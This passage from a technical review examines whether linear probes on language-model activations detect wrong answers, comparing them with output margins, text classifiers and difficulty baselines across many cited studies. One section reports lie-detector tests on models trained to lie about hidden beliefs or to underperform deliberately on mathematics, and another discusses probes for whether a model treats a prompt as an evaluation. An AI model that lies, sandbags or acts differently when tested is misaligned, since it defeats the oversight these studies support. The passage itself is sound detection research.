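| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8-billion-parameter model gave worse written answers than the 4-billion-parameter model because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. Its margins were still good, so reading them directly avoided the problem.

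Even a small lead can help find the remaining errors. The 4B model got 82 conclusions wrong, and the probe gave the correct verdict on 63% of them, or about 52. Since the probe was 95.0% accurate overall, it must also have disagreed with about 30 of the model's correct answers. Someone who flagged every disagreement would check about 82 answers and find about 52 errors. A user would need to know whether this finds more errors than checking the 82 answers with the smallest margins, but that is unknown.

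The probe's AUROC of 0.964 also comes partly from the conclusion's wording. Word overlap between premises and conclusion scored 0.759, and a classifier using a general-purpose text encoder scored 0.642. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, making it impossible to tell whether the conclusion followed, a probe still scored 0.817. It did especially well on negated conclusions, which tend to sound less plausible. When the false conclusion differed from the true one only by swapping the roles of two things, removing the premises reduced the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592, so in those cases the activations did reflect a check of the conclusion against the premises.

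### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than guessing, comparing the margin with the probe can show what went wrong. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Output margin | Probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | A new threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | Ranks well | Reading the activations |
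| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing a linear probe can offer |

A user needs the activations only in the concealed case. Real models can fall between these cases. The 0.6B model was mostly miscalibrated, but the probe beat the margin by 0.076, which suggests some concealment too.

A method that always finds hidden knowledge can't show whether a model has any, so Villuri and colleagues also built a task on which the method should sometimes find none. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left; move 2 units up". The model has to judge whether a stated final position is correct. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps, so true and false positions look alike as a group. A probe given only the stated position scored 0.500.

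The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no signal to detect. On paths of two or three steps, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The activations apparently contained a partial result that had not reached the output. The probe's lead of 0.118 is the study's strongest evidence for using one, though a score of 0.704 would still leave many errors undetected.

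One failure doesn't fit the scheme. When the prompt asked for arbitrary labels, "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one version. The ranking was almost perfectly reversed, so fixing it requires reversing the score rather than moving the threshold.

### Errors that show on the surface

The logic test restricts the model to one-word answers, so the form of an answer can't reveal whether it is right. When Villuri and colleagues instead had models write their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as length, format and completeness, matched or beat the probes. With two language models grading the 4B model's answers strictly, the features had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. With lenient grading, the figures were 0.970 and 0.837. Combining the features with the probe brought no improvement.

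The explanation is that these models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which anyone could see. Four facts about the question, including the number of premises and the depth of the proof, predicted wrong answers better than a probe on activations from before the answer.

Poor labels made the probes look better than they were. Villuri and colleagues first graded answers by searching for keywords, which marked 15.7% as correct. Strict grading by the language models marked 5.5% as correct. A keyword label depends partly on an answer's surface features, so a probe that detects those features can predict the label, even on new questions.

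The result is weaker evidence about better models, which rarely write incomplete answers. For example, the probe of Subhnil and colleagues still slightly outperformed text features on mathematics problems.

Benchmarks can also introduce shortcuts. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six collections of answers. Four of the collections put both a correct answer and a wrong one into the prompt. A method can then succeed by detecting differences between the texts, whether or not the model would have made the mistake.

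To measure how much of the label is already in the wording, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only the similarity between the words of the wrong and reference answers. This gave an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used collection. The AUROC was 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. This control needs the reference answer, so it can't be used on new answers that don't have one.

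The DRIFT probe applies logistic regression to the differences between activations at four upper layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but the score dropped to 0.62 when Llama 3.3 70B wrote its own answers to the questions.

Supervised probes still did well on HaluBench, one of the two collections that *PARALLAX* classes as freely generated. DRIFT and a probe like that of Azaria and Mitchell both reached 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B, and both averaged 0.88 over 12 models. Average token probability scored only 0.56 with Llama. However, HaluBench may contain shortcuts. *PARALLAX* describes the text control as at chance (0.5) on such collections, but its results list 0.77 for HaluBench. If 0.77 is right, the probes beat the text control by about 0.14 rather than 0.41.

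The weakest results came from RAGTruth, a collection in which models answer from source passages. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, although their own results include one at 0.78 and one at 0.39. Their claim that the benchmark is unsolved for methods that read activations goes too far, because the probes of Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.88 to 0.89 on what appears to be the same collection. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 responses, while *PARALLAX* used 500 in total, which could explain much of the difference.

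The study also found that most label-free methods performed close to chance, including HaloScope, which scored 0.51 on TruthfulQA. The study's version of HaloScope scores how poorly a few main directions reconstruct an activation, but it omits the classifier that Du and colleagues train afterwards. The result therefore doesn't refute the original method, though it is a reason to test HaloScope before relying on it.

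### Evidence for a signal beyond the text and the output

Some studies report a much larger lead for the probe. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had Qwen 2.5 3B solve mathematics problems in numbered steps, then predicted from the first step alone whether the final answer would be correct. A probe on the activation at the end of that step had an AUROC of 0.787, against 0.590 for a TF-IDF classifier on the step's text. The model's stated confidence was little help, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

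On complete solutions, the probe reached 0.953. Agreement among five sampled solutions scored 0.823, P(True) 0.721 and token probabilities 0.676. The probe needed no extra samples, and 20 training problems were enough to reach this level.

The gap of 0.20 between activations and text probably overstates how much information the text lacks. The activation at the end of the first step depends on the problem as well as the step, while the text classifier saw only the step. A probe could therefore gain an advantage just by recognising hard problems. TF-IDF also captures little of a text's meaning. In one of the study's examples, the model calculated how much milk a farmer collects in a week by multiplying the daily amount by 30. It rated its confidence at 5 out of 5, and the probe correctly gave the solution a high error score. But a reader could catch this mistake from the text alone, since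 a week has seven days.

The first-step result also comes from a small sample of 89 solutions, with a confidence interval from 0.634 to 0.840. On those solutions, a probe applied at the end of the complete solution scored 0.800, not 0.953. The study gives good evidence that activations contain an early signal, but it is unclear how large an advantage that signal offers over a competent reader.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tests more directly whether a probe repeats the model's confidence. The target is each token's loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Carmichael correlates the probe's ranking of tokens with their ranking by loss, after removing from both what the model's highest token probability and the activation vector's length predict. For GPT-2, this control reduced the correlation from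 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, it removed 60.3% of the correlation on average.

Carmichael also trained a small neural network to predict the loss from GPT-2's last layer and controlled for its predictions. A correlation of 0.140 remained, so the middle layers contained information that this network could not recover from the last layer.

The practical test applied probes trained only on Wikipedia text to three instruction-tuned models and three sets of questions: reading comprehension, medicine and TruthfulQA. Carmichael flagged the 20% of cases that the probe scored worst and, separately, the 20% with the lowest output confidence. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, the probe caught 10.9% to 13.4% of errors that confidence missed.

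That sounds like a clear benefit, but random flags would catch some of those errors too. If confidence catches a share R of all errors, then random flags on a share f of the cases will catch

f × (1 − R)

of the errors without help from confidence. For GPT-2's next-token errors, Carmichael calculates that random flagging would catch 13.0% at a 20% flag rate, compared with 14.9% for the probe. At a 10% flag rate, the figures are 8.1% and 10.8%. The probe therefore adds 1.9 and 2.7 percentage points.

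Carmichael gives no random baseline for the question-answering tasks. The 13.0% baseline for GPT-2 implies that confidence caught 35% of errors there. If confidence also caught 35% on the question-answering tasks, random flags would account for the whole "one in eight". If it caught 60%, random flags would find only 8%, and the probe would add about four or five points. The result therefore can't show whether the probe is useful.

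The probes were also close to chance on fluent falsehoods in TruthfulQA, with AUROCs from 0.499 to 0.568. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain such failures by arguing that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. Some wrong answers form their own clusters and are easy to detect, but others have activations that largely overlap with those of correct answers.

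In some models, Carmichael found almost no signal beyond confidence. The remaining correlation was about 0.09 for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.286 for Llama 3.2 1B. Activations may still help detect wrong answers in the two larger Llama models. On the multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, activations added more for Llama 3.1 8B than for Qwen, even though Carmichael's measure was much higher for a Qwen model of similar size. Token loss and answer correctness are different targets, so users have to measure the gain on their own task.

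### Hard questions and wrong answers

A probe can reach a respectable AUROC even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each, and gets the easy one right eight times and the hard one twice. A probe that uses only the question could score every answer to the easy question 1 and every answer to the hard question 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.80 across the twenty answers.

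Pairing each of the ten right answers with each of the ten wrong ones gives 100 pairs. In 64, the right answer is to the easy question and the wrong one is to the hard question, so the score ranks them correctly. In 4, the reverse is true, so the score ranks them incorrectly. The other 32 pairs are ties between answers to the same question, and each counts as half. The AUROC is (64 + 16)/100 = 0.80, but it is 0.50 on pairs from the same question.

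Recognising hard questions still helps someone decide which answers to check, but a few facts about the question may identify the hard ones as well as activations do. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the share of correct answers ranged from 62% in one category of questions to 20% in another. Activations improved the prediction of correctness by 2.4 percentage points over the best baseline that used only the prompt. Within two individual categories, the differences were +3.0 and −2.5 points. All three differences were within the variation between test folds.

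According to the paper, there is a reason to expect this. The model itself decides whether to refuse a question, so its activations must contain that decision in some form. The model need not represent whether an answer is correct, because that depends on the world.

Another check is to replace the model's activations with those of a different model reading the same question. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, in *Masked by Consensus*, found that this made no difference in standard tests. They suggest that models tend to get the same questions right, which would hide any special knowledge a model has about itself. A probe on question activations may therefore mostly measure how hard the question is for models in general.

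Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. Kirin applied this to the early forecast from the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Adding the probe to the token probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.243. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, the gain was 0.153. When the baseline also included six facts about the question, such as proof depth and prompt length, the gain fell to 0.053, with a confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

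But question difficulty does not fully explain the probe's results. Among 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe gave the right answer a higher score 74% of the time. The baseline did so 52% of the time, about what guessing would give.

Kirin then investigated what the probe was detecting. In a larger group of 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one 78% of the time. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the other pairs. It may have picked up signs that the model was rushing to a conclusion, which would not help detect mistakes made in slow, careful reasoning.

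The text contained the same signs. A TF-IDF classifier given the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned as a text classifier, ranked 72% correctly. Across questions in the first set, DeBERTa reached an AUROC of 0.770, slightly above the probe's 0.758, but DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523 when Kirin changed how the answers were labelled. On school mathematics, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, which is consistent with guessing.

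Code suits this comparison because a model can write several programs for one problem and unit tests can grade them. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models, which repeatedly revise a partly masked program instead of writing it from left to right. They used a difference-of-means probe to distinguish passing from failing programs for the same problem. The probe's best AUROC ranged from about 0.67 to 0.82 across six models.

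They also tested whether the probe detected only coding style. They made small changes to programs, such as replacing < with <=, and compared changed programs that passed the tests with others that failed. The probe still scored 0.670 on one set of problems and 0.692 on another, so it detected more than the code's general appearance.

The probe compared less favourably with confidence. For one diffusion model, DiffuCoder, the probe scored 0.842 and a measure of how spread out the token probabilities were scored 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, the probe scored 0.677 and token probabilities scored 0.703. The DiffuCoder test had only 19 problems with both passing and failing programs, and Miglani and colleagues chose the probe's layer using the same data they scored it on. The probe's lead of 0.004 is therefore no evidence of an advantage. They did not report results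 for the probe and confidence combined, so the probe could still add information that confidence lacks.

Yuan and colleagues made a similar check in their reasoning study. For four models, they compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, using 13 to 24 problems per model. Wrong solutions had error scores that were on average 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations higher. If the scores are roughly normal, this corresponds to AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69, much lower than the 0.953 for Qwen 2.5 3B across problems. When they used the probe to choose among 12 solutions from that model, accuracy was 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote.

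Same-question tests leave out every question the model always gets wrong, because there is no right answer to compare. They would therefore miss errors caused by a firmly held false belief. In the DiffuCoder test, 101 of the 120 problems dropped out because the programs all passed or all failed. A careful evaluation therefore reports both how much the probe improves on a difficulty baseline across all questions and how well it ranks answers to the same question.

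### How a better baseline reversed a result

Choosing among the options of a multiple-choice question also means comparing answers to the same question. In the first version of *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a set of school science questions with five models. The probe's direction picked the correct option 45% to 80% of the time, compared with 35% to 48% for the models' own probabilities. The gap was wider on TruthfulQA, at 72% to 81% compared with 29% to 40%. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that models contain more information about correctness than their outputs reflect.

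The newest version, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, compares the direction with baselines in which the model answers by letter, across 12 models. The direction generally scored below the best of these baselines, except on TruthfulQA.

The main reason for the reversal is probably the baseline. The first version gave the model a question and one option at a time and measured the average log-probability of the option's tokens. This penalises a correct option for being oddly worded. A model may assign a high total probability to photosynthesis as the way plants make food, but divide it among "photosynthesis", "by photosynthesis" and "through a process called photosynthesis". A correct option with a less likely phrasing can then score lower than a wrong option that sounds more natural.

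With lettered options, the prompt lists all the choices together and the model answers with A, B, C or D. Each option's score is the logit of its letter, so it no longer depends on how likely the option's wording is as text. Comparing these logits extends the output margin to four answers. The first version's baseline measured how natural each option sounded as well as whether the model treated it as correct, so much of the apparent hidden knowledge may already have been available in the output.

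In the first version, the direction also had the advantage of learning from 50 questions with known answers, while the probability baseline learned from none. A fairer comparison would have given the baseline those questions too, for example to correct a preference for certain wordings or letters.

This could also explain the exception. The text control in *PARALLAX* suggests that true and false answers in TruthfulQA differ in wording. In the first version, the direction worked well on TruthfulQA only when it was learned from TruthfulQA's own questions. When it was learned from science questions instead, the gain for three small models fell from 38–45 percentage points to 5–13. The direction may reflect the typical wording of true answers in TruthfulQA. Training a text classifier on the same 50 questions would test this.

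## When the questions, the prompt or the model's beliefs change

A probe that beats every baseline in a fair test can still fail later, because any test covers only some questions, prompts and kinds of error. New questions are the best-known cause of failure. The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found using trivia questions performed close to chance on school mathematics. Scores can even reverse. In a lie-detection contest described in EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, all five linear probes showed a statistically significant reversal on at least one dataset unlike their training data. A user with no checked answers from the new dataset wouldn't notice the reversal.

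Even if the questions stay the same, detection can fail when the wording around them changes, when the model is playing a character, or when the model believes its wrong answer.

### The wording of the prompt

Tests would be misleading if a model behaved differently during them, so several groups have tried to detect from activations whether a model treats a prompt as a test. They average the activations for prompts that announce an evaluation and subtract the average for prompts that look like ordinary use. This method doesn't specify how a prompt should announce an evaluation. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much that choice matters.

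Noël wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs and built a direction from each. The task text was identical in every pair, so any difference between the 36 directions comes from the framing. Two directions built from the same pair, but from separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. Directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

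A short calculation gives an idea of the cost. Suppose the right direction has an AUROC of 0.90 and activations vary equally in every direction. A probe at a cosine of 0.37 to it keeps 37% of the distance between the two group means, while the spread within each group stays the same. Its AUROC is

Φ(0.37 × Φ⁻¹(0.90)) = 0.68

The framing also determined whether the probes' scores seemed to rise or fall with model size. Noël scored each direction on 400 items labelled as testing or deployment, using four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and correlated the score with model size. One pair of framings gave a correlation of +0.94, and changing only the wording for ordinary use gave −0.82. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two published studies disagree about the sign, and both their results fall within the range of these correlations. The choice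 of model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Four models are very few for a correlation, but both signs also appeared in two other model families.

Part of the published scores may have nothing to do with evaluation. A classifier that only counted words separated the 400 items with an AUROC of 0.993. When Noël scrambled the labels that define a direction, the resulting directions still scored 70% to 116% as high as the published ones. The scoring method helps explain this because it uses the best layer and counts an AUROC of 0.3 as highly as one of 0.7.

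Adding test items barely improves reliability. Noël measures reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models, and the conventional target is 0.80. With one framing it was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Noël recommends using about nine or ten framings, reporting the score for each, and reporting the score that a direction with scrambled labels gets under the same rules. The figure of nine assumes that models differ as much as the published scores suggest. Given the differences Noël measured among the four Qwen2.5 models, no number of framings would reach 0.80, but ten would be enough for the OLMo-2 family.

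These experiments concern probes for evaluation awareness and, in one check, for refusal. A probe for wrong answers should be less exposed, because of how researchers build it. In Noël's set-up the framing is what distinguishes the two groups, so its wording goes straight into the difference between the means. A correctness probe normally takes its right and wrong answers from the same prompt. If that prompt adds a fixed vector p to every activation, the difference is

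(μ₁ + p) − (μ₀ + p) = μ₁ − μ₀

and the direction survives. But the midpoint moves by p, which can ruin the threshold. Take the toy probe from the first section, with w = (3, 4) and length 5, and suppose that a new set of standing instructions adds (−1, −1) to every activation. Every score falls by 7/5 = 1.4. The ranking of the ten answers is unchanged and the AUROC is still 0.83, but a threshold of 0 now flags seven answers instead of four. It catches all four wrong answers, along with three of the six correct ones instead of one. If half the answers in a log came from the old instructions and half from the new, the ranking across the whole log would suffer too.

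A prompt can do more than add a constant. Asking for step-by-step reasoning changes where the answer appears and what the model has computed by then, so a direction fitted on short answers may no longer work. A tester can tell these failures apart by running the same checked questions under each prompt likely to be used, with the probe and threshold unchanged. If the AUROC stays the same but the share of flagged answers jumps, the threshold needs adjusting. If the AUROC falls, the probe needs training answers from the new prompt. Without checked answers, the tester would notice the jump in flags but couldn't tell whether the model was making more mistakes.

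### A model in character

Some prompts change which statements a model calls true. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, told models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then accepted as true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed in 1500, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The readings of truth probes on these statements also shifted towards "true".

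The persona produces many more false answers and also makes the probe more likely to rate them as true, which is a bad combination for error detection. A user who had tested the probe only on a plain assistant would not have seen either effect.

A possible explanation is that the persona changes a "truth" signal inside the model and the answer follows from that signal. Ghosh tested this by removing the truth directions. The usual way to remove a direction is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

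h′ = h − (h · u)u, where u = w / ‖w‖

With the toy probe, u is (0.6, 0.8), and removing the component along u turns the activation (3, 2) into (0.96, −0.72). If the persona worked through the truth directions, removing them should have moved the answers back towards the modern view, but it reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. Ghosh also tried a probe at the position of the generated answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences.

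So a readout can closely follow a model's answers without helping to produce them, as Kumaran and colleagues also found at some positions in Gemma. If the persona separately changes the feature that the probe reads and the features that drive the answer, these features may not change together under another persona or after further training.

Ghosh is fairly confident about the persona's effect but less certain about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Removing a linear direction leaves any information that the model stores in another form. The result shows that these directions carry little of the effect, but the model may still use some representation of truth when it answers.

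Personas also make it less clear what counts as an error. If a history teacher asks a model to play a scholar of 1500, "the Sun goes round the Earth" fits the role but is false, so whoever labels the answers has to choose which standard to apply. The same problem can arise without obvious role-play. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a model fine-tuned on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain falsehood. The model acted as though it believed the falsehood only when its instructions identified it as Qwen3. The experiment studied behaviour without using probes, but it suggests that "what the model believes" can depend on a line of text that a probe's makers never varied.

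*When role playing do models believe what they say* includes a useful control. It compares two kinds of statement on the same topic, both false today, one that the persona would endorse and one that it would reject. If adopting the persona raises a probe's truth scores only for the statements the persona would endorse, the scores are following the character's views. If scores rise for both kinds, the persona has shifted them more generally, and adjusting the threshold might help. The tester must know which statements are false to detect either outcome.

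### Errors that the model takes to be true

A probe that perfectly measured what a model takes to be true, under every prompt, would still miss a large class of errors. When a model answers sincerely, it writes what it takes to be true, so the probe would approve the answer whether or not it is correct. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the probe should rate "Sydney" as highly as it rates "Paris" for France. Better probes and more layers wouldn't help, because they would still measure the model's beliefs rather than whether those beliefs are correct. The Gemma verdict probe of Kumaran and colleagues, which learned to approve whatever the model approved, comes close to this case.

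The argument works if the readout follows whatever leads the model to give its answer, so it doesn't depend on a strong theory of belief. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* gives philosophical reasons for pessimism about reading beliefs from activations, and reports failures of both supervised and unsupervised probes on a 30-billion-parameter model.

*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) uses a version of the liar paradox to prove that no probe can capture truth, even in principle. Its example is the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe's output is FALSE, the sentence is true, and if the output is TRUE, the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong either way. Jansma's small probe for Qwen3.5-4B was right on 94% of 36 ordinary test sentences, with mistakes only on arithmetic, but its scores for such paradoxical sentences were erratic. The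 proof is sound, but this limit is separate from the problem of false beliefs, and few users need to audit sentences about their own probe. False beliefs matter more in practice because they affect plain questions of geography or medicine.

#### What uncertainty can and cannot reveal

A probe can be useful without measuring what the model believes. It can instead measure the model's uncertainty or the question's difficulty, since both correlate with error. But a probe that measures uncertainty misses the errors a model makes confidently. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 with 95% confidence and 20 with 50% confidence, and these confidence levels are accurate. It will make about 4 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. A probe that flags the 20 low-confidence answers finds 10 of the 14 errors, or 71%. Now suppose the model also has ten misconceptions, each of which turns a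 confident right answer into a confident wrong one. The probe flags the same 20 answers but finds only 10 of 24 errors, or 42%.

How well the reply works therefore depends on how many errors are confident ones. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested three models on 4,000 questions from PopQA, a collection of factual questions, and allowed them to answer "I don't know". For each question they took the model's most likely answer and five sampled ones. They sorted the wrong answers by what happened in the samples:

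| Kind of error | What the samples contain | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer reachable | At least one correct answer | 71 | 33 | 35 |
| Uncertain | No correct answer; the wrong one appears at most twice | 180 | 123 | 328 |
| Confident | No correct answer; the wrong one appears at least four times | 259 | 83 | 576 |

Excluding errors repeated exactly three times, which form a separate group, confident errors made up 51% of the total for Llama, 35% for Qwen and 61% for Gemma. Repetition is only a sign of belief, since a model may also repeat a guess. But neither resampling nor a measure of hesitation is likely to expose these confident errors.

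The table probably undercounts reachable errors. If a model gives the correct answer in 15% of samples, all five samples will miss it 0.85⁵ = 44% of the time, and the question will then be counted as having no reachable answer.

Sadeghi and Becker trained a probe on the activation at the end of the prompt to separate questions with a correct answer among the six from questions without one. They compared it with the entropy of the first answer token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. In Llama and Gemma, the probe was better than entropy at picking out the wrong answers for which a correct answer was reachable. With refusals included, it was better in all three models. So the activations contained some information about whether a correct answer was reachable that the entropy lacked.

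The probe flagged uncertain errors 21 to 32 percentage points more often than confident ones, as would be expected if it largely detects uncertainty. Entropy separated the two kinds of error at least as well as the probe in every model.

The training labels also push the probe that way. The models declined to answer most of the questions, and these refusals made up 68% to 92% of the group with no correct answer. The probe therefore mainly had to tell questions the model would decline from questions it would get right. A direction trained on wrong answers alone might treat confident errors differently, but Sadeghi and Becker did not train one.

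They also steered the models towards "unknown". Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and here the direction was the difference between the means of the two groups. The share of uncertain errors that turned into refusals rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. For confident errors, the rise was only 5, 4 and 2 points, about as small as the rise of 7, 3 and 1 points for correct answers.

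Steering also recovered few facts. Among errors with a reachable correct answer, it corrected 11%, 3% and 3%, while a random direction of comparable strength corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. The groups are small, but most likely some answers were nearly tied, and almost any change to the activations could switch them.

#### What difficulty can and cannot reveal

Question difficulty gets around the argument better than the model's uncertainty does. A probe trained on checked answers can learn that the model often gets a certain kind of question wrong, even when it shows no hesitation. After seeing enough errors like "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, the probe might give a low score to any question about the capital of a country whose largest city is better known. It would then catch some false beliefs without detecting what the model believes. But it would have learned this pattern from the checked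 answers, and there is no reason to expect the pattern to help with questions about medicine.

In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering. On questions close to the training data, the trained confidence followed the model's true accuracy. In other domains it followed consistency, meaning how far the model's answers concentrated on one option. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this ability carried over to other datasets. They learned to track accuracy later, and only for questions close to the training data.

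Yax and colleagues fine-tuned the models, so their result isn't conclusive evidence about what a probe on a fixed model can do. But fine-tuning has more freedom than a linear probe, so it's hard to see why a probe would find a general signal of error that fine-tuning missed. Carmichael's Wikipedia-trained probes scored near chance on common misconceptions, which also suggests that probes don't find such a signal.

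The belief argument therefore applies to a probe that reads only belief and, in a weaker form, to one that reads uncertainty. Supervised probes can partly overcome this limitation, but only where their makers have checked enough similar answers. A tester can measure the problem by sampling each checked question several times, grouping the wrong answers by how often the model repeats them, and reporting error recall for each group. An overall recall of 60% could combine 90% recall on errors the model rarely repeats with 30% on those it repeats often. A tester cannot see the problem on unchecked answers, because the written answer, the output margin, the repeated samples and the probe may all agree on the same false answer.

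### Mistakes and lies

Many studies of truth probes aim to catch lies, and it is easy to read their results as if they concerned mistakes. Under the definition in Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a model lies when it makes a false statement that it believes to be false. An honest mistake is a false statement without that contrary belief. A lie detector can, at least in principle, look for a mismatch between belief and statement:

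| The model takes the capital of Australia to be | It writes | Case | Mismatch | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Sincere and correct | No | No |
| Canberra | Sydney | Lie | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | Honest mistake | No | Yes |
| No settled answer | Sydney | Wrong guess | No | Yes |

A perfect mismatch detector would flag only one of the three wrong answers. It would not flag the honest mistake or the wrong guess, which is correct behaviour for a lie detector.

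Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested four lie detectors, two of which were activation probes. The first, the Apollo probe, averages its scores over the tokens of the response. For the second, which they developed, the researchers ask the model whether it lied and apply the probe to the activation at its yes-or-no answer. The third detector uses the probabilities the model assigns to yes and no when it is asked unrelated follow-up questions. For the fourth, another language model reads the full transcript, including the reasoning, and judges whether the model lied.

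One set of tests used models instructed to lie about trivia they knew. The other used 13 models that the researchers had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of underperforming on mathematics in English. Earlier models of this kind may have only learned to recite a false statement, which isn't lying. Cooney and colleagues therefore kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also checked that the gender and mathematics beliefs affected other tasks. For example, a model trained to believe that the user is female should choose feminine forms when it translates the user's sentence into French.

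Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so a detector that flags nothing scores 0.50. The three detectors that don't read the reasoning had the following medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
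| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge that read the reasoning did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This result is partly an artefact, because the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief.

Part of the Apollo probe's drop comes from its threshold. An AUROC of 0.75 means that its scores still partly separated lies from honest answers, but a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary responses no longer did. The cause of the drop also differed between detectors. When instructions rather than training produced the gender behaviour, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector were already near chance. The "did you lie?" probe still reached 0.85, so training probably caused its drop. All 13 models derive from two closely related Qwen models, and lies that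 arise in some other way could be easier or harder to detect.

These results don't show that probes fail on honest mistakes. The trivia test included only questions that the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, and the trained models were asked about their own hidden behaviour, not general facts. Detecting mistakes also differs from detecting lies in more than difficulty. A lie should leave the correct answer somewhere in the activations, as Dingeto's results suggest, while a mistake may leave only signs of hesitation that a practised lie would lack.

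In the evaluation, the detectors did well on lies that researchers had produced with instructions and much worse on lies that came from training. Error probes could likewise seem more reliable than they are if they are tested on wrong answers that come from a test-writer, from planted errors or from a prompt that tells the model to be wrong. A probe meant to catch a model's own mistakes needs to be tested on such mistakes, including the ones the model repeats with confidence.

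## Flagging answers before deployment under a review budget

A tester who chooses the prompts can also have someone check the model's answers, and so can test a probe on the model's own mistakes. If every prompt already has a reference answer, comparing the model's answer with it is simpler and more accurate than using a probe. Probes become useful when checking is slow or expensive. For example, a bank might want a model's answers to 10,000 questions about company accounts but have analysts who can check only 2,000. The bank can use those 2,000 verdicts to train and test a probe, then use the probe's scores to help the analysts decide which of the other 8,000 answers to look at.

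### Setting up the test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix everything that affects the answers, including the model version, its numerical precision, the instructions and the length limit. Fix the review budget too.
2. Draw a sample of prompts from the same source as the rest, collect the model's answers and have people or a program check them.
3. Split the checked answers by question. Fit the probe on one part and use another to choose settings such as the layer.
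4. Choose a cut-off, which can be a fixed share of the answers or a fixed score.
5. On a part that has played no role so far, count the errors among the flagged answers and among the rest.

Splitting the training and test data by question may not be enough when several questions share a source. Wang (2026, *Confidently Wrong*) tested probes on questions about company filings and found that having the same document in both sets inflated the AUROC by up to 0.03.

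The fifth step measures what a tester most needs to know, which is how many errors remain among the answers that nobody will check.

### What fifty reviews can achieve

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. A person reviews the 50 with the lowest scores and finds 40 errors. Error recall is 40/200, or 20%. The other 950 answers contain 160 errors, so the error rate among them is 16.8%, compared with 20% before the review.

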